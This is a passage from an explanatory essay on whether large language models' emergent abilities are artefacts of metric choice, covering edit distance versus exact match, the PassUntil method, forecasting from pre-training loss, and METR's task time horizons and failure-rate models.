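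Another objection is that edit distance may reward digits that a model got without using the underlying procedure. For 47 × 68 = 3,196, a model can get the last digit from 7 × 8 = 56 and the first by rounding the problem to 50 × 70 = 3,500. If it answers 3,506, half its digits are correct, but it hasn't carried out the multiplication. Wei makes a related point that because 15 + 23 is 38, any credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance does seem arbitrary here, since it treats 37 and 98 as equally close to 38. Wei adds that users want exact answers on many tasks, which is a reason to report exact match but isn't evidence about how the ability developed.

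Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, give some evidence that a model can get better at predicting digits separately from learning the procedure for addition. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the test problems by how the loss on each changed during training. Grouping by the ordinary loss curves recovered only the positions of the digits. They then split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved, and this also recovered the skill of carrying. A score based on digits could therefore improve before the model learned to carry. We don't know whether GPT-3 learned arithmetic in this way.

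The gap between the two largest models is also a problem. OpenAI offered no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the 2022 paper had placed GPT-3's jumps at 13 billion for three-digit sums and 175 billion for longer ones. Measured by edit distance, the largest model scored about as the trend in the smaller ones predicted, but results from these four models can't show how performance changed within the gap.

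### Counting jumps across a benchmark

Most other model families were closed to outside queries, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with 39 preferred metrics. They reasoned that a real jump should appear under every reasonable metric. To find candidates, they used an existing formula:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step between neighbouring model sizes)

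The formula gives a negative result if the lowest score comes from a larger model than the highest score does. Scores of 0, 1, 0, 2 and 60 from five successively larger models give about 38, while a steady climb of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 gives 4. The formula ignores how far apart the model sizes are, so a wide gap between two models can make smooth progress look emergent.

At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any possible emergence. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, only 4 metrics did, and multiple-choice grading and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

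The 92% is less decisive than it sounds, because multiple choice and exact match are so common that they would account for many of the jumps even if the metric had no effect. Comparing metrics on the same task is a better test. Wei and colleagues had done this for three text-generation tasks, and performance on all three jumped under every metric available. Schaeffer and colleagues have an answer for one of those metrics, ROUGE. In a simulation, a version of it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%, so it too can exaggerate a change. Their appendix has no such analysis of BLEU or BLEURT.

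Jumps in multiple-choice scores need a different explanation from jumps in arithmetic scores, because a model usually has to get only one token right. The distortion comes from a cut-off, since a question scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Each question's score therefore changes abruptly, but the benchmark average rises gradually if questions cross the cut-off at different model sizes. The average jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size. This could happen if a model gives all the options nearly equal probabilities, so that a slight improvement makes the correct option the most probable on many questions at once.

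Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that searching enough combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and they count about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. Their preprint puts the total at about a million combinations, but the product is 88,000, which is still large enough for the warning to apply.

### When a smooth score measures the wrong thing

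Schaeffer and colleagues next took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a falling Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more. Suppose every question has four options and each is correct equally often. A model that always picks the first option with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, but the second has half the score because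 it isn't overconfident. This effect may well have influenced LaMDA's scores, since Wei and colleagues had noticed that its larger versions gave less extreme probabilities.

Du and colleagues then calculated what guessing would score on the four LaMDA tasks. The published values suggested to them that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options. In that case, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA beat these baselines. The smaller models' smooth improvement would then have been progress towards the score for guessing, not towards answering the questions. But any smooth curve that starts worse than guessing and ends better has to cross the baseline somewhere, so this doesn't show that the ability arrived abruptly either.

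The probability of the correct answer has a similar problem when used alone. Du and colleagues note that it can rise along with the probabilities of plausible wrong answers, in which case the model has learned what an answer looks like but not which one is right. To test for gradual progress, researchers need a continuous metric that also separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Jumps made on purpose

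Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in measured ability in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small autoencoders of various sizes, which are networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly for some cut-offs. They got similar results when they gave a network credit only for classifying every handwritten character in a set correctly.

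These experiments prove that a metric can create an apparent jump in a model family that improves smoothly, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models, which could have more than one cause. In a caption in the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities are "created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the conference version, they softened that conclusion to say that the choice of metric can explain these abilities without fundamental changes in the models, but they kept the stronger claim in the caption's opening line.

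### A threshold that survives the change of metric

Du and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence against the claim that metrics explain all sudden abilities. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at regular points in training on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the text the models learned from, instead of against size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

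On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Du and colleagues think these four improved later because they are harder. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole reason, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

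They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This score has no cut-off, so it should have shown gradual progress on the questions, but it stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards the 0.75 that a model gets by giving every option the same probability.

This rules out the scoring cut-off as the cause of the flat stretch on these two exams. It doesn't rule it out for the maths problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match on the final answer, so small improvements in each step of a solution could have gone unseen. Once the models passed the threshold, their scores climbed gradually. The result is a bend in the curve, which fits the 2022 definition of emergence but not the idea of an ability that appears all at once. The figure of 2.2 has no general meaning, because the loss depends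 on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

### Abrupt changes within one training run

Comparing finished models gives only a few widely spaced points, but researchers can save a single model many times during training. One well-known abrupt change during training is the formation of induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, they look back to the first A B and predict C. Barez and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which these heads formed within a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. To measure how much the model gained from additional context, the experimenters subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. This measure has no cut-off and does not require several things to be right at once, yet it changed abruptly in the same window.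 Overall loss showed only a small bump.

The experimenters also changed the architecture so that a one-layer model could form the necessary circuit. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, which is evidence that the circuit caused the ability.

Other training runs show how an average can hide such changes. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports clear transitions in how language models handled phrases while their overall loss declined smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues explain that if a model learns many things abruptly but at different times, the changes add up to a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the reverse can happen, with a sharp score hiding smooth progress.

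Hong and Hong (2025) present *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* as an answer to the metric objection, but it is less convincing. They trained a model of only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and found a sudden shift from fragments to real words that didn't show in the loss. One of their measures, the number of correct words, counts a word only if every letter is right, so it is a form of exact match and has the problem they wanted to avoid. They also tracked average word length, which doesn't have this problem.

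A model's abilities can change suddenly even when the mechanism behind them develops gradually. In an effect called grokking, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones for a long time, and then its loss on the new ones drops sharply. Barez and colleagues describe a study of networks that learned a form of addition this way. The circuit for the general method grew gradually throughout the period before the drop, and the improvement came once the circuit was complete and the network had discarded what it had memorised. The loss on new examples is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the sudden drop.

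Evidence from training runs bears only indirectly on the debate about model size, because an ability that appears abruptly during training may still improve smoothly from one finished model to the next. However, these runs do undermine the inference that if overall loss falls smoothly, each skill must improve smoothly too.

### Some jumps or all of them

Recent surveys still present the question as open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as sudden, then reports that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. They do not settle which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

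I think the evidence shows that metrics and small tests produced some of the reported jumps, with GPT-3's arithmetic the clearest case. But the induction-head result and the flat stretch on MMLU both persist under suitable continuous metrics, and even one such case disproves the claim that all jumps come from metrics and small tests. Schaeffer and colleagues never made that claim. They wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as denying that language models can have emergent abilities, and they limited their conclusion to cases already published. Even among those, they tested only a few tasks closely, and their LaMDA test is open to the objection about guessing.

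Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no metric but improves steadily under a finer one. Wei accepts that accuracy might rise smoothly if we could test models of every size in between, but would still call the ability emergent, because we couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. For Schaeffer and colleagues, emergence requires a sharp change in the outputs themselves. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether an ability is emergent even when they agree about its curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) avoids this by defining emergence relative to a metric, a series of models and a set of test questions. Anyone claiming emergence then has to specify all three, and a jump under exact match doesn't contradict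 steady progress in edit distance.

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the debate over metrics misses the point. On this view, abilities are emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple units and can't be reduced to what any one unit does. That may be true, but it doesn't show that abilities appear suddenly, since a model could acquire such an ability slowly.

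Showing that a metric caused one jump also doesn't make it possible to predict when the next will come. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in that sense the abilities are "still unpredictable."

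## Whether graded scores make progress predictable

Tianshi Li's complaint was about forecasting, not how abruptly a score rises. A steep curve can be easy to forecast if we know its formula, and it can be hard to predict when a smooth one will change slope.

In the simple model of exact match, where answers have five tokens and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, the scores were 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The scores rise steeply, but their negative natural logarithm falls from 8 for the smallest language model to 4 for the next. Anyone who knows that it keeps halving can forecast 2, 1 and 0.5 for the three larger models, which correspond to scores of 14%, 37% and 61%. By contrast, Du and colleagues scored MMLU with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option, and nothing in the flat part of the curve indicated where it would start to rise.

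To forecast the steep curve, a researcher needs both the right formula and an accurate measurement of the smallest model's 0.03% score, which is hard to get.

### Success rates too small to see

On a test of n questions with one attempt each, the score moves in steps of 1/n. If a model has a success rate of q on every question, the chance that it gets none of them right is

(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−nq)

With 100 questions, the model with a success rate of 0.03% scores zero about 97% of the time, and the next model, at just under 2%, does so about 16% of the time. A score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with any success rate up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The success rate could therefore rise a hundredfold, from 0.03% to about 3%, while the measured score stays at zero.

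Partial credit is one way round this problem, because even a failed answer then carries some information. But a rising edit-distance score doesn't tell us how often a larger model will get the whole answer right. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, made this objection and kept the strict pass-or-fail test. They improved its resolution, which they define as the smallest difference in success probability that a test can detect, by letting the model try each question many more times. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

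1. Sample one answer at random from the model and check it.
2. Repeat until r answers have passed, where r is as low as 1 or 2, or until the number of attempts reaches a cap such as 100,000.
3. Record the number of attempts, K, and give the question a score of r/K.

If a model first passes a question on its 2,000th attempt, the score with r = 1 is 0.05%. A single attempt would almost certainly have scored zero.

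Stopping after so few passes makes the score too high on average. For a question a model gets right once in 1,000 attempts, the expected score is about 0.7% with r = 1 and 0.2% with r = 2, instead of 0.1%. A lucky early pass raises the estimate far more than an unlucky late one lowers it, and averaging over many questions doesn't remove the bias. The bias matters more for the absolute level of the score than for comparing a forecast with an outcome measured in the same way.

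### Forecasting a model before training it

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They assumed that the pass rate depends on the number of parameters N as

pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. This is the simple exact-match model again, written for a whole answer. They fitted the constants to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the pass rate of the largest. One version fitted a single curve to the average score on a task. The other fitted a curve to each question and averaged the forecasts, since a model may have mastered the easy questions while it still fails nearly all the hard ones. Where a hard question had too few passes to fit, they used the model's loss on the correct answer as a guide.

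| Task and model series | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best-known result, the forecast for HumanEval in series 1, was also the most accurate of the eight, off by only 0.05% of the actual value. In Emoji Movie, a model names a film from a string of emoji. Fitting a separate curve to each question gave a forecast that was 19% too high for this task, and the simpler method did better. These forecasts extrapolated a short way, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one. Still, pass rates of around 0.3% would look like failure on an ordinary test, and the small models' even lower rates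 were enough to forecast them roughly.

OpenAI had already reported predicting some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. As Hu and colleagues point out, OpenAI did not disclose the method, and it acknowledged that it still could not predict other abilities.

### Curves that speed up

Better resolution did not make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. Under their formula, each tenfold increase in model size divides the negative logarithm of the pass rate by the same factor. On five of the tasks, the factor grew with model size, so a forecast from the small models would have underestimated the pass rates of larger ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed, even with 100,000 attempts per question. Each task had only 20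 questions, so the exact relationship between model size and pass rate is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". They proved that having to get several steps right can't cause it, though the product rule can make a strict score look abrupt. If every step follows the formula, the negative logarithm for the whole task is the sum of those for the steps. As models grow, the slowest-improving step makes up more and more of the sum, so improvement by this measure slows down or at best continues at the same rate. The same holds for independent criteria in a rubric.

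Hu and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and succeeds if the best one works. A mechanism that starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over, and progress speeds up. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the results better than the original formula, but it has twice as many adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is superficial. If their explanation is right, a forecaster could measure small models perfectly and still miss a mechanism that hasn't taken over yet.

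Researchers can also look for simpler tasks that small models can already do and whose scores correlate with scores on the harder task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment with such proxy tasks, which found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than others but still partly predictable.

### Why the wrong options matter

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses already gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined where predictability is lost on these tests. "Downstream" capabilities are those that researchers measure on tasks, as opposed to the loss in training. Their answer follows the calculation of a score step by step:

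1. The model gives the correct option a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of its probability among all the text the model could produce next.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the options on offer gives the correct option's share.
4. The question scores 1 for accuracy if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is also based on the shares.

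The log-likelihood of the correct option doesn't depend on the wrong options at all, but the share, the Brier score and accuracy do. In this invented example, a larger model has learned to favour the correct option but has also become fond of one wrong option:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 4% | 8% |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 3%, 2%, 1% | 10%, 1%, 1% |
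| Correct option's share | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.500 | 0.615 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The probability of the correct option doubles, its share stays the same, and both published scores get worse.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on five families of models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions for log-likelihood, but on only 40% for the correct option's share. The Brier score was about the same as the share, and accuracy was lower. The other benchmarks had a similar pattern. The scores ranked in the same order, from log-likelihood as the most predictable to accuracy as the least, in at least 82% of the comparisons.

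Part of the drop at the last step is arithmetic. A yes-or-no score that switches from wrong to right and stays right can't correlate perfectly with compute, and its correlation exceeds 0.75 only if the switch comes in the middle half of the models. That doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because both of those scores are continuous.

The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, but here it was barely more predictable than a hard cut-off, even though we might expect a smooth score to do better. A score that removes a jump is therefore not necessarily predictable. To forecast accuracy, researchers would have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question, as well as that of the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise together with compute, which gives some hope of doing so.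 But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

These correlations are for single questions, and an average over many questions may be easier to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work in which averages over dozens of benchmarks had clearer trends than individual tasks. They also argue that shifts between wrong options don't simply cancel out in an average, because whether a shift matters depends on how close that option was to the correct one.

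### How often the forecasts hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data on formulas that predict task performance from pre-training loss. Performance should form a straight line after a suitable transformation, but it did so closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The share of tasks that researchers can predict may differ from 39%, because a curve that departs from a straight line might follow some other formula, and a good fit to existing models doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the next one.

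*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly reports that well-chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity in task performance. It adds that forecasts should work better when the training data stays the same. Under that condition, experiments from 2025 found that pre-training loss corresponded closely to ability, even when the researchers changed the model's size, architecture or way of dividing text into tokens. AI developers change their training data often, so the condition is hard to meet when comparing successive commercial models.

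Randomness in training also makes progress harder to predict. Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in size and seed, then tested them on problems longer than those in training. On addition, the scores at many sizes clustered high or low, with little in between. Depending on the seed they chose, they could get a series of models that improved smoothly with size or one that jumped suddenly.

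Suppose that successful runs score 95%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of a successful run is 20%, 50% and 80% at three model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 23% to 50% to 77%, but each individual model scores either 5% or 95%. A developer who trains one model of each size will usually see a jump from 5% to 95%, and in a fifth of cases a larger model will do worse than a smaller one. Even a perfect formula for the average would therefore give only the odds that the next model succeeds.

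*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the same kind of chance within individual training runs. It uses ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned which earlier tokens to draw on to predict the next one in a given task. These learned dependencies are called attention patterns. The models are thousands of times smaller than current commercial ones, and training ten frontier models to measure how much chance still matters at that scale would be too expensive.

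### When the loss itself changes pace

Because task scores are this erratic, one could instead forecast from pre-training loss alone, which is continuous and averaged over a great many tokens. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that AI developers use it to set shared limits. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for the average cross-entropy loss per token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40%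 to 47%.

Progress was not steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. Anyone extrapolating the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have expected a fall of about 0.022 in the whole of 2026. After February, OpenAI made that much progress about every seven weeks.

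A measurement problem could account for some of the bend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a possible failure to correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, long before the bend, so it's an unlikely cause. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that the test sample is small.

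The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow period was as unusual as the fast one, and neither slope would be a good guide to the next few years.

The bend also doesn't disprove the scaling laws, because the record plots loss against date rather than compute. Under a power law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall by less each year, so an acceleration requires faster growth in compute or better training methods. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against compute, which could help separate these two causes. But a forecaster in 2025 who knew the law perfectly would still have needed to know how much compute OpenAI would use and how much its methods would improve.

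### From loss back to abilities

Even an accurate forecast of loss does not show what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 pace, it would take five or six months to get there from 0.76. But the range gives little indication of which capabilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

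Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success, loosens the connection further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but notes that it doesn't reflect this later stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability index on which higher is better:

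| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index.

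Loss and ability have also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four capability metrics sped up around the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, stayed on a linear trend. In 2026 the loss departed sharply from its trend while two composite indices of capability stayed on theirs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

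## Time horizons and long tasks

A rise from 127 to 149 on a capability index is hard to interpret because the index has no natural unit. METR's time horizon instead expresses ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon is not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

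### From passes to a length of time

METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would, becomes the task's length.
2. The AI agent attempts each task several times on its own, about eight times in the original study and six now. Each run counts as a pass or a fail.
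3. Researchers fit a curve to the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The original suite had 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their lengths ranged from one second to 30 hours. Examples include picking out a shell script among four files (3 seconds) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). The curve is a logistic one:

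success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, the odds of success are h to t, so an agent with a one-hour horizon passes a four-hour task 20% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, almost exactly the four-to-one ratio that β = 1 gives.

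Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, but grew at nearly the same rate. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

### Where the pass mark sits

Many of METR's tasks are pass-or-fail by nature, but others have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs. Kwa and colleagues convert these scores to pass or fail by setting a threshold for each task. In HCAST, a set of software tasks, the threshold is the target score the human participants were trying to reach. In RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks with a nominal length of eight hours, it is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

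In this invented example, people's average score on a task rises by 0.1 each time they work twice as long, from 0.50 after 4 hours to 0.60 after 8 and 0.70 after 16. An agent scores 0.45, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66 in six runs. If this were the only task and β were 1, the horizon would be the task's length multiplied by the odds of passing.

| Pass threshold | Runs passed | Horizon, if the task still counts as 8 hours long | Horizon, if its length is the human time needed to reach the threshold |
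|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 6 | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 0.60 | 2 of 6 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 0.65 | 1 of 6 | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours |

The outputs are the same in every row. In a real suite, results on the other tasks constrain the curve, so the horizon moves much less. Matching the length to the threshold, as METR does, also reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, as the last column shows.

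A high threshold also creates a floor effect. On RE-Bench, GPT-4o passed no runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% and o3 passed 40%, so pass rates could not separate the weaker models. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think continuous scoring captures more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstates the horizon, because averaging 0.5 is easier on most tasks than matching a person half the time. It probably overstates the growth rate too, since long tasks are more likely than short ones to have continuous scores.

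### A long task as a chain of steps

The simplest explanation for why success falls with length is the product rule, with required steps in place of criteria. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and any error is fatal, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
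|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look like stagnation on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Halving the failure rate per step is enough to double that length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slowing progress on short tasks is compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

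The formula assumes that accuracy is constant from step to step and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written reasoning, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy were constant, it would be at most 95.5% per step. The first step was also the easiest, since the total starts at zero.

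Part of the decline comes from a model's own earlier errors. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, accuracy on the 100th turn fell as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models stayed accurate with a long history if it was correct, but got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

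Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, matters more for partial credit than for all-or-nothing scoring. It begins only after the first error, when an all-or-nothing score is already zero, but it can keep lowering the share of steps the model gets right.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If the formula holds, GPT-5 failed on about one step in 10,000.

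### A constant rate of failure

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon:

success probability = 0.5^(t / h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

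For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 0.25 of the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. All of these are below 0.32, so the deviation looks systematic. Success falls more gradually with task length than it would under a constant failure rate.

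Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that the constant rate was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds an exponent k to the half-life formula:

success probability = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

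| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 11% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve are nearly the same on long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Hamilton found that the two curves fit the data about equally well. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

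A good exponential fit doesn't show that tasks are chains of steps. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) found that success on 50 computational mathematics problems fell roughly exponentially with human solving time, but they note that such problems often depend on one correct insight rather than a long, error-free derivation. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an interpretation that doesn't require a chain, in which a task's length acts like an opponent's strength in chess. With β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes a four-hour task as often as a player of strength 1 beats one of strength 4.

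### Recovery, and tasks of unequal difficulty

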